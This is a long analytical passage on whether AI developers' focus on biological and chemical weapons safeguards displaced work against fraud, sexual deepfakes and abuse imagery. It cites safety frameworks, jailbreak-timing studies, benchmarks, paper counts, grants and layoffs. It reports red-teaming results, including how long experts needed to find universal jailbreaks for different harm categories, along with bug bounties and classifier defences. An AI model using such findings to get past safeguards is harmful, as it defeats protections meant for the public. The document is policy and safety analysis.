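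Bad advice from the models explains part of the trial's result. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a policy research institute, reviewed the participants' transcripts and notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). On the DNA task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people in the chatbot group had the right materials but only 12 finished, which made poor laboratory technique look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled in the laboratory, so the others might not have done as well with better advice. According to the reanalysis, 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

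Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. This is the judgement of people with long laboratory careers. However, more than nine in ten of the trial's participants failed at the core tasks, even though they had equipment and materials that an attacker would need to obtain.

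Developers' statements about newer models are more worrying than the trial. Anthropic uses a lower threshold for models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for models that could help make new ones. In June 2026 it judged that its Sonnet 5 model gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, and that the more powerful Mythos 5 had reached the lower threshold and fell short of the higher, though less clearly than earlier models had. Anthropic wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Mythos 5.1 also met the lower threshold, which Anthropic described in September as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

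These are a company's judgements of its own products. MCNAIR, which reviewed the judgement on Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to run larger human trials and to let outside parties develop new tests for the higher threshold and assess the risk independently.

Cases from actual use are still ambiguous. The September misuse report described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic said it could not assert that any of them intended harm. Because they were working scientists, their cases provide little evidence about novices.

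The case for putting weapons first is therefore stronger in late 2026 than it was when companies added precautionary safeguards in 2025. The displacement criticism is partly about those earlier decisions, made before anyone had run a large laboratory trial.

### Neglect with other causes

A third group agrees with the critics about the harm but not about its cause. Some evidence for this view comes from the critics, such as Calo's remark that investors rewarded technology companies for cutting ethics and security teams.

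Companies have weak commercial reasons to prevent some kinds of harm. A massacre traced to its model could ruin a developer, but the developer loses nothing when a scammer uses its chatbot to write to a pensioner, who may lose her savings. A filter also costs the developer money and drives away customers. Suppose 10 million people a day ask a chatbot for help with an email and 1,000 of them are scammers. A filter that catches 90% of the scammers and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else would block 900 scammers and about 100,000 honest customers. A company would have little commercial reason to turn it on, whether or not it also worked on weapons safeguards.

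AI as Normal Technology gives evidence against a simple version of this argument. It observes that in cybersecurity, ordinary economic pressure has kept losses from everyday attacks manageable, while markets price rare catastrophes badly. If that applied to fraud, companies would be more likely to neglect weapons than scams. A bank that has to refund its customers has a reason to stop fraud, but there may be no company that loses money when a deepfake of a woman spreads. So commercial incentives probably explain the neglect of intimate imagery better than the neglect of fraud.

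Other causes lie partly outside developers' control. Laws against possessing CSAM restrict how a company can test its own defences, and many offenders use open-weight models on their own computers. Users can also turn to another company's model when one refuses. Singh reports that when Claude rejected a request in Anthropic's virus case, the intermediary platform automatically passed it to other models with more permissive safeguards.

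That example weakens the reply because it comes from biology. Open-weight models and permissive rivals undermine weapons safeguards too, and the large developers built those anyway. Outside tools can explain why a company's work on abuse imagery would achieve little, but they don't explain well why it would put more effort into weapons, where it faces the same problem.

### Where the replies conflict

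The expected-harm calculation assumes that a team working on weapons cannot also help scam victims. If the methods carry over, the choice is much less stark, because the weapons team would also spare some of those 20,000 victims. Someone who says both that the work helps everyone and that weapons had to come first is defending a trade-off while denying that it exists.

The difference is easiest to see by asking what would have happened if developers had done half as much work on weapons:

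| View | Work on present-day misuse would have been | Effect overall |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons work displaced it | Greater | Better |
| The two share methods and attention | Smaller | Worse |
| Weapons deserved priority | Greater | Worse, because the risk of mass death would have risen |
| Neglect had other causes | About the same | No gain for today's victims |

People holding any of the four views could cite the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. A critic can argue that this money might have paid for work on abuse imagery. Someone who believes in shared benefits can point out that the lab will also use AI to speed up research into medicines and vaccines, though that research would not help victims of fraud. A defender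 of the priority can say the sum is proportionate to the threat of a pandemic. Someone who attributes the neglect to other causes can reply that the companies would not have pledged this money to fight scams.

Several factual questions divide these views:

- Did the strongest protections go to weapons because companies gave them more people and money, or because those requests are easier to block?
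- Did researchers, grants and staff leave work on present-day misuse for work on weapons, or did the new work bring in new people?
- When the public and legislators become more worried about catastrophe, do they do less about fraud and deepfakes?
- Does a classifier or refusal method built for weapons requests also stop scams and abuse imagery, and at what cost to honest users?
- How much of today's abuse passes through systems that the large developers control?
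- How much do current models add to the chance of a successful attack, beyond what a determined person could do with the internet?

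## Which harms AI developers protected against most strongly

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of how well AI companies guard against different harms. Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute attacks companies' safeguards and works with the companies to fix the weaknesses it finds. On one model, the team needed about 5 hours to find a jailbreak that worked for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful categories.

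The team was looking for universal jailbreaks, ones that would carry a person through a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. Getting a model to say something offensive once did not count. The team also compared models released at different times and models from different developers, always by how long its experts had to work:

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
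| Kind of request, on the same model | About 10 minutes (other harmful categories) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes (earlier model) | Over 7 hours (later model) |
| Developer, among recent models (biological misuse) | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The AI Security Institute reports that the effort needed to bypass safeguards rose 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, across two leading models released between 2024 and 2025. That is still only about one working day for an expert, although the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

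### Why biological requests are harder to get through

Davies attributed the gap between categories to "dedicated investment from companies" in a subset of misuse requests. The model's general ability cannot explain the gap, because both times come from the same model. Across models, the institute found that scores on a standard capability test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well each model withstood attacks in a public competition (R² = 0.097).

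The institute's other explanation, that few people have an innocent reason to ask for this kind of biological help, is harder to dismiss, though the 40-fold result helps somewhat in weighing it. Biological requests did not become less innocent in six months, so the increase must have come from something the companies did. Several had added new training methods, models that monitor conversations as they happen, and quicker repair of known jailbreaks. However, the institute did not name the two models, and they may have come from different developers. If so, part of the 40-fold difference would be between companies rather than over time, though it would still reflect how much each company had done.

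Work on safeguards may also achieve less in other categories. If a hundred working days raised the time needed to bypass safeguards on pathogen requests to 5 hours, the same effort might raise it to only 30 minutes for scam messages, because they look much like genuine letters.

Sexual material about children could help separate the two explanations. It has almost no innocent use in a chatbot, so if innocent uses were the main obstacle, developers should be able to defend this category about as well as biology. If testers could get such material in 10 minutes too, lack of effort would be the better explanation. Davies gave a single figure for the other categories together, so his result cannot show which explanation is right, or how well the model resisted requests related to fraud or harassment in particular.

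The measurements also cover only a few models, and Davies himself called time "a pretty rough metric". The time depends on how skilled the attackers are and which attacks they already know. A 10-minute time may overstate protection against fraud, because someone who wants one convincing fake bank letter does not need a universal jailbreak, and the institute found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. It may also understate protection, because a company may catch a scammer later by watching the account.

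### What a company does for a risk it tracks

The safety frameworks help explain where the effort went, because they commit a company to particular steps for some risks and not others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is a detailed example. For each tracked category of risk, OpenAI writes a threat model describing how someone could use a model to cause severe harm. It then sets capability thresholds and tests new models against them.

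OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold. At the "Critical" threshold, the safeguards must be in place during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified them. A group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to senior management, which decides. OpenAI also said it would have outsiders evaluate tracked capabilities and try to break the safeguards when it judged that a release warranted this. It does not automatically take any of these steps for harms outside the tracked categories.

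OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the model to the harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability involved.
- The harm is severe, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in the sense that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools available in about 2021.
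- The harm is immediate, or nobody can put it right afterwards.

Sexual deepfakes arguably meet every criterion except severity. How they cause harm is well documented, and a company can test whether its image model will produce them. Forgers could make such pictures before 2021, but not this cheaply. Once a picture has spread, nobody can fully withdraw it. Fraud also fails on severity. If a wave of AI-assisted scams cost a million people $2,000 each, the $2 billion total would be at most a hundredth of the "hundreds of billions" that the framework requires.

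OpenAI explained this high bar in a footnote. It wrote that its other safety work covers many lesser harms, and that the bar was meant to ensure that the worst risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". Like the critics, OpenAI assumed that lesser and greater harms compete for attention, since it would need such a rule only if it feared that the lesser could draw attention away from the greater. The footnote is about priorities, though, and does not show that OpenAI moved any engineers from one kind of work to the other.

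### The persuasion category

OpenAI has added and removed one category in its documents, and critics could reasonably cite it as a present-day harm that the company dropped.

In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI graded models by the level of human persuasion they could match at almost no cost. A "medium" model could write as persuasively as a typical person, such as the author of a newspaper opinion piece. OpenAI said such a model would be a significant aid to "typical scams or spear phishers". Spear phishers send deceptive messages tailored to a particular victim. A "high" model could sway a whole country, and a "critical" one could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest.

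OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models with a medium score, so it could have released a model that gave ordinary scammers significant help. The category was designed to prevent the manipulation of elections and whole populations, and fraud was only an example of a level of risk that OpenAI was willing to accept.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, Fortune, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI described the change more mildly, saying that it would continue to study persuasion and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole.

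Some of the objections came from people who worry about catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the removal of persuasion the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had thought its inclusion was one of the best things about the original framework, and pointed out that other companies' frameworks lacked it. He also noted that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category, the new class for dangers the company wanted to study further before deciding whether to track them.

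OpenAI did put nuclear and radiological weapons in that class, explaining that the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is largely classified and the materials are hard to get, so nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. The revision that dropped persuasion therefore also removed two of the four kinds of CBRN weapon from the strictest rules, which would be odd if OpenAI had simply been shifting its attention from present harms to weapons.

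OpenAI partly restored persuasion as a risk category in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. One of the framework's four categories is "harmful manipulation", which covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Unlike the other three, it has no graded levels of risk. OpenAI called its approach exploratory and said that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand.

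| OpenAI document | Scale of harm it is concerned with | Categories | Place of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm to many people | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | Scams illustrate "medium" persuasion, which OpenAI could release |
| April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | None; OpenAI investigates misuse under other policies |
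| May 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | None named; manipulation concerns public opinion |

The 2026 threshold is far lower than the earlier ones, but the words "single incident" still make it hard for fraud to qualify. The hypothetical wave of scams costing $2 billion would exceed the sum, but it would be a million separate incidents. The definition of loss of control includes a model that, acting on its own, does something that would be extortion or theft if a human did it. But a person who uses the same model to extort money from a teenager with a fake nude picture does not clearly fall under any of the four definitions.

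### Maynard's four filters

Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, 2026) compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He finds that acute, quantifiable risks appear throughout them. Less tractable risks, such as manipulation, tend to appear where the law requires companies to discuss them and to be missing from most of the frameworks companies write for themselves. He calls the missing ones "orphan risks".

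Maynard identifies four filters that decide which risks survive: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Weapons risks pass all four fairly easily. Companies can ask a model laboratory questions and score the answers, the possible harm is enormous, outsiders can check the scores, and a strict filter on pathogen requests loses few customers. Scams do badly on all four. The dangerous output is often an ordinary-looking letter, and each loss is small next to a pandemic. An auditor would struggle to say how many scammers a company should have caught, and a strict filter would drive honest users to a competitor.

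Competition can affect weapons safeguards too. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. Among other conditions, OpenAI must disclose the change publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

If Maynard is right, scams would have stayed off the lists even if nobody had worried about AI and weapons, because they would still have failed to meet the same criteria. His account supports the claim that developers neglected scams, but for a reason other than displacement.

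Maynard also uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it. His clearest case is manipulation, which OpenAI dropped by choice and restored under new rules. The term is much less informative about fraud and abuse imagery. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Like the companies, the regulators left scams and sexual deepfakes off their list, so the differential for them is close to zero, however much harm they do.

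The paper is a preprint. Anthropic's Fable 5 model wrote an earlier version under Maynard's direction, and he then spent three days rewriting it himself, so a model made by one of the four companies helped prepare a comparison of all four. The dates and categories in OpenAI's own documents support what he says about persuasion. The four filters are his interpretation, and other readers of the same documents might choose different ones.

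### The scope of Anthropic's strongest safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the measures for users as "narrowly focused" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The measures were meant to prevent extended help with a whole process, beyond what people could already manage without language models.

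According to passages of Anthropic's announcement collected by the website AI for Less Suffering, the measures "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN". They are also not meant to stop jailbreaks that work only in particular cases, or to keep people from extracting single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. At first they applied only to biological weapons, which Anthropic believed accounted for "the vast majority of the risk".

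Within that scope the protection was thorough. Anthropic required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". It used classifiers to restrict what the model could answer, and ran more powerful ones afterwards to find jailbreaks that had got through. Employees vetted the organisations and information security of users who needed unrestricted answers. Anthropic also paid outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks.

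A bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, offered "substantial rewards" for universal jailbreaks of these defences. Such payments affect where skilled people look. A researcher who finds a reliable way past the weapons safeguards can expect to be paid under this scheme. The ASL-3 measures were never designed to stop the model from writing romance scams, so the company would need some other reason to act on a report of that problem.

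Outside testing has followed a similar pattern. Davies cited OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers as examples of his team's joint work with companies. The institute's longest published times from such testing are for biological misuse. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises outside evaluation for tracked categories, so testers' hours under it would go mainly to biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

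In March 2025 Anthropic introduced another CBRN threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. It has since applied its strongest methods to cybersecurity. In 2026 it published a detailed list of the harms that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not designed to prevent, together with a draft scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Hacking already has many victims, so a company can evidently extend this kind of protection from a feared future harm to a current one, but Anthropic did so first for a category that the safety frameworks already tracked.

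### Chemical weapons and explosives

Some specialists think even the weapons work is too narrow. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay for TIME, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that companies and the institutions advising them concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They welcome the attention to pandemics, but say that states, terrorist groups, chemical weapons and improvised explosives get significantly less. Some companies publish tests of whether a model could help cause a pandemic, but give no details of whether it could help with a chemical or explosive attack.

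Hersman and Nelson's main technical point is that viruses are a poor stand-in for other weapons. Making a nerve agent such as sarin involves different steps from growing a virus, so a model might be safe on one and dangerous on the other. This contradicts OpenAI's 2025 approach, which combined biological and chemical weapons in one category, prioritized biological tests because biological attacks could be more severe, and used the results as indicators for the whole category. If they are right, a model could pass those tests and still be useful to someone planning a chemical attack.

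Hersman and Nelson also argue that smaller attacks may give warning of larger ones, because a person who uses AI to plan a chemical attack today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". They want companies to do more about probable threats as well as apocalyptic ones. Their argument comes from a concern with weapons, but it is nearly the same as the one critics of the CBRN focus make about fraud and deepfakes. Hersman and Nelson do not measure how much effort each threat receives, and they suspect that companies held back on some promises partly because the companies lacked classified information.

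The essay describes strong protection against a set of biological requests that Davies called "a pretty narrow category", and weaker protection against other harms, including chemical weapons and explosives. A theory that weapons work took resources from fraud work would also need to explain why so much of the weapons field got less protection. Ranking dangers by their worst possible outcome explains both gaps, since a pandemic virus ranks above sarin, and sarin ranks above a scam.

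### Fraud and abuse work outside the frameworks

Developers still did some work on the harms they protected against less strongly. When OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework, it pointed to other work on present harms, including a February 2025 report on malicious uses it had disrupted. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that works on ways to record where a picture or video came from, and it supported state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. Such records could help people recognise a deepfake, but they cannot undo the harm to the person shown in it.

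Anthropic's general classifier and misuse reports also fall outside the frameworks, as do the companies' child-safety rules and account bans. Someone who read only the frameworks might wrongly conclude that the companies did nothing about scams.

Companies promise much less about this work, however. Maynard calls OpenAI's handling of persuasion after April 2025 "real" but "discretionary", with no published thresholds and no responses promised in advance. The difference would matter most when a company has to cut costs. Suppose it has twenty people working on weapons safeguards and twenty investigating fraud. If it cut the weapons team so far that it could no longer show its safeguards were sufficient, then under its own framework, it could not release the next powerful model. But it could halve the fraud team without breaking any published promise, and outsiders might never find out.

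The frameworks could therefore displace work on other harms without anyone intending it, since managers under pressure tend to protect work that can delay a product. Any such effect would show up in staffing decisions, which the frameworks do not record, so they are not evidence that it happened.

### From unequal protection to displacement

The evidence for unequal protection is good. Government testers measured it, Anthropic described the narrow scope of its strongest measures, and OpenAI explained why it had set its threshold so high. Showing displacement also requires evidence that protection against fraud and abuse would have been better if companies had done less on weapons.

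Jailbreak times from a single point in time cannot show whether work on biological safeguards displaced work on other harms. In the 40-fold comparison, testers broke the earlier model's biology safeguards in 10 minutes, the same time that other harms took on the model Davies described. Biology may therefore have started out as poorly defended as everything else and then pulled ahead. If jailbreaks in other categories took 10 minutes both before and after the biological work, protection in those categories did not fall. But the biological work still displaced improvements if companies would have raised that time to an hour without it. Testers would need jailbreak times for each harm over several years, and some idea of what the engineers would otherwise have done, to settle the question.

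Comparing developers would be more informative. Recent models' safeguards against biological misuse held for between about 30 minutes and about 5 hours, so some developers put less into them than others. If weapons work takes effort away from work on other harms, a developer whose model gives way in 30 minutes on biology should, other things being equal, do better on scams and harassment than one whose model lasts 5 hours. If the less protected model is weaker on everything, the more likely explanation is that some companies spend more on safeguards of every kind. The institute's published comparison between developers covers only biological requests, so this test remains to be done.

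## Whether research papers, grants and staff moved

If weapons work took people and money away from efforts against fraud and abuse imagery, there should be signs of it outside the AI companies' engineering teams, in the papers researchers published, the grants foundations made and the jobs companies cut. Papers are the easiest of these to count.

### Conference papers

The largest count is *Whose Safety?*, in which Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro covered 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by four machine learning conferences, three language processing conferences and three AI ethics conferences. They used a language model to sort the papers into four classes by title and abstract. The ethics class holds research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The safety class holds research on preventing misalignment, misuse, loss of control and help with CBRN weapons in highly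 capable systems. The third class holds work on the reliability of narrower systems, and the fourth holds everything else. A second model reread the 8,374 ethics and safety candidates and dropped those in which the concern was only a side note, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9-fold |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8-fold |
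| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38-fold |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025. The share of safety papers rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, when their number went from 160 to 580. But the number of ethics papers still grew faster than the conferences did. Safety papers did not need to take their places, because the conferences accepted about 13,200 more papers in 2025 than in 2020, and only about 1,250 of the additional papers were on safety.

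The result that best supports the critics comes from the seven conferences on machine learning and language, where the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025, against 6.4% for safety. Silva and Oduro do not read this as a retreat to specialist venues, since the three specialist ethics conferences' share of all ethics papers fell from 40% to 32% after 2022. A share can also fall while the number of papers rises, if the total grows faster. Silva and Oduro believe that the safety movement's influence and money have shifted politics away from present harms, but their data don't measure either one.

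Their classes also fit this dispute poorly. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 761 are about how models work internally, 422 are about attacking models to find weaknesses, and 398 are about training models to behave as intended. Only one has biological risk as its main topic, and 11 test for dangerous capabilities. Some of the attack papers, and some of another 124 on safeguards, probably discuss weapons, but the published totals don't show how many. Most of the 38-fold growth was outside weapons research.

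The ethics class is also a poor count of work on present-day misuse. Fairness and privacy make up about two-thirds of it, and it has no heading for fraud, harassment or abuse imagery. A paper on stopping a chatbot from writing scam messages would probably be counted in the safety class, whose definition includes misuse. Some of the growth in the safety class that critics object to could therefore come from work they want.

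On the three-part test, the study shows that safety research grew, but not that weapons research did. It found no fall in ethics research, but has no evidence on whether ethics research would have grown faster otherwise. It covers only main conference tracks, not journals, workshops or company reports.

The size of the boom in safety research also depends on how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and counted work on model robustness and explanation as safety. Of the papers that appeared in both collections, Silva and Oduro classified as ethics 81% of those Roytburg and Miller had labeled ethics, but classified as safety only 27% of those Roytburg and Miller had labeled safety.

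Roytburg and Miller also studied co-authorship and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. If the two groups rarely mix, safety probably grew more through newcomers than by recruiting from ethics. But co-authorship can't settle this, because a researcher who moved from fairness research to safety in 2023 and then wrote only with safety colleagues would make the two groups look more separate.

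Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched papers from leading AI conferences for keywords. The number of papers touching on safety rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025, and the main topics throughout were false information and discrimination. Malicious use came third, with substantially fewer papers. That category combines CBRN weapons, CSAM and cybersecurity, so a rise in its total would not show which of the three had grown.

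Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the technical documents that seven developers published with their models. Cybersecurity and CBRN threats got more attention in the last two years of the period, as the critics would expect. But the developers had dealt with hate speech and harmful content from early on, and the two researchers do not report that this stopped. A topic counted if a document discussed it, reported testing for it or included a promise to reduce it, so the search shows which topics the companies covered but little about how hard they worked on each.

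The complaint in *Brainrot* is about other harms, namely addiction to chatbots and the loss of skills through relying on them. Chalkidis and Søgaard found 10 papers on cognitive and mental health among some 18,000 in 2025. They suggest several reasons why researchers neglect such subjects:

- Laws push companies towards some risks, such as discrimination.
- Companies prefer work that makes customers trust the product.
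- Some harms are easier to identify in a piece of text or an image.
- Researchers choose problems on which they can make quick progress.
- Academics tend to follow the industry's agenda.

Chalkidis and Søgaard do not list weapons among these reasons, which they admit rest heavily on their own perception. Several of the reasons, such as the difficulty of identifying harmful text, would also apply to fraud.

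### What the companies published

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

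Company research increasingly concentrated on the stages before a model's release, mainly alignment and testing. Companies paid less attention to bias, and Strauss and colleagues report that only academic researchers now study it. This is a decline in company work on a present harm, though bias is a different problem from deliberate misuse.

To find papers on risks that appear after release, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for groups of keywords. The group covering misinformation, spam and phishing turned up 8 company papers and 53 university papers. The universities had published a little over twice as many papers on generative AI as the companies, but more than six times as many in this group. Eight papers in five years from five of the richest companies in the field is good evidence of neglect, at least in published research. The count is probably somewhat low, because the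 search would miss a paper on romance scams that used none of the keywords. No group of keywords covered sexual deepfakes.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an ideology centred on existential risk, but they test neither explanation. Their risk categories also leave out CBRN weapons, so their tables cannot show whether papers on weapons increased as papers on bias declined. They found that several institutions published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. Reporters had suggested that the company was holding research back from competitors. If so, some of the missing work on present harms, and some work on weapons, may exist unpublished inside the companies.

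An earlier review, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It included only research on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents, which leaves out everyday fraud and harassment. Even within that scope, weapons were a minor subject. Thirty-one papers were about making better use of human feedback in training, and 19 were about how models work internally. Nine were about testing for dangerous capabilities, and two were about making models forget dangerous skills. Even if all 11 of these were about weapons, they would make up 14% of the total.

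Delaney and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because companies do more research that also makes their products useful. Training on human feedback, for example, makes a chatbot more helpful to customers. They also point out that a company may keep safety research unpublished so that attackers do not learn what they have to defeat. This reason is especially strong for weapons classifiers, so published papers probably understate the companies' weapons work. Only internal staffing records could correct for this.

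### What jailbreak researchers tested

Researchers who try to jailbreak chatbots usually take their forbidden requests from a shared list, called a benchmark, so they can compare results. These lists show which harms the researchers had in mind.

*LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier lists of harmful requests. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 requests covering five types of crime. More than 20 of them ask about bombs, some in almost identical words. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, one of which combines chemical and biological weapons with illegal drugs. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) has 313 requests in six categories, including hate and harassment, sexual content, and disinformation. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has ten behaviours in each of ten categories, including fraud, harassment,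 and a sexual content category that includes child sexual abuse material.

Two other benchmarks give weapons more space or their own category. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, has twelve hazard categories, one of which is indiscriminate weapons. WMDP, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in 2024, tests for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and has no category for fraud or abuse.

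| Benchmark | Size | Categories | Place of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 requests | 5 types of crime | More than 20 requests about bombs, or about 4% |
| HarmBench | 510 behaviours | 7 | One category, shared with illegal drugs |
| StrongREJECT | 313 requests | 6 | No category of their own |
| JailbreakBench | 100 behaviours | 10 | No category of their own |
| AILuminate | More than 24,000 requests | 12 hazards | One category |
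| WMDP | 3,668 questions | 3 subjects | Biology and chemistry, 1,681 questions, or 46% |

Apart from WMDP, these benchmarks are mostly about ordinary misuse, which counts against a strong version of the displacement argument. This is especially true of HarmBench, because several of its authors work at the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement. HarmBench devotes 100 of its 510 behaviours to copyright, a commercial and legal worry.

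One reason for this pattern is that the benchmarks draw on the companies' own rules for users, which forbid fraud and harassment as well as weapons. HarmBench uses the policies of four companies, StrongREJECT those of five and JailbreakBench OpenAI's. The safety frameworks seem to have had much less influence on these lists. The lists are not independent, since JailbreakBench took 18% of its behaviours from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition.

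A benchmark also affects which defences researchers have reason to improve. Suppose a benchmark has 100 requests, 10 of them about weapons, and a model refuses those 10 but answers 30 of the other 90. Its failure rate is 30%, and better weapons safeguards would not lower it. A researcher who wanted a better score would have to work on scams, harassment and other ordinary misuse. In published jailbreak research, the incentive therefore mostly favoured this work.

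Tseng and colleagues still found large gaps. They wrote 630 questions covering 76 types of crime, drawn mainly from California law. Earlier benchmarks had barely covered 41 of those types or had omitted them. They tested 16 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and found them more vulnerable to requests about crimes against society, such as drug trafficking, than about crimes against individuals, such as harassment. Those models are now old, but the result does not fit the idea that developers had given crimes against individuals the lowest priority.

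Adding benchmark questions about a harm would not necessarily help its victims. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or could have. The incidents most often involved misuse or failures in deployment or governance, and less often defects in the model. They call this finding provisional because coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure. If it holds up, the number of benchmark questions about children is a poor measure of how well they are protected.

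On the three-part test, WMDP shows that researchers built new tools for weapons risks in 2024. The general lists kept their fraud and harassment categories that year, so there is no sign that work on those harms fell. Without a fall or a shortfall in that work, weapons research can't have displaced it.

### Grants

None of these studies measures funding. Funders announce amounts, but the announcements can't be combined into a comparable series because they cover different periods and mix several subjects, and many are pledges paid out over years.

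The $336 million from Open Philanthropy that Müller and Spielkamp cited went to alignment research. In November 2023 the White House said ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest, for purposes such as protecting democracy and workers. In October 2025 Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, pledged $500 million over five years to similar causes. Neither commitment was specifically for work on fraud or abuse imagery.

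ROOST, a non-profit that builds free online-safety tools, including tools for detecting CSAM, started in February 2025 with about $27 million from backers that included OpenAI and Google. The United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £300 million, is more than ten times as large. Critics can fairly cite that gap as a sign of what the companies value, but two projects don't show how the companies divide their whole budgets. OpenAI also supports both, which shows that a company can fund one without refusing the other.

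Funding for weapons-focused safeguards clearly grew, which meets the first part of the test. But foundations' public-interest pledges also grew, and nobody has published totals for work on fraud and abuse imagery that would show a fall. Government grants and companies' own budgets are better places than foundations to look for a causal link, because there the same officials and managers choose between the two kinds of work.

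### Layoffs and cancelled research

The clearest losses were in staff, beginning in November 2022, when Twitter laid off about half its employees after Elon Musk bought the company. Yoel Roth, who then led its trust and safety department, said his department had lost about 15%. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which advised product designers on responsible AI, as part of 10,000 job cuts. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.

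Both cuts came before any developer had published a safety framework, and both were part of much wider layoffs. Calo's explanation, that investors disliked the expense, fits them much better than displacement does. Twitter, a social network, also had no weapons safeguards to staff.

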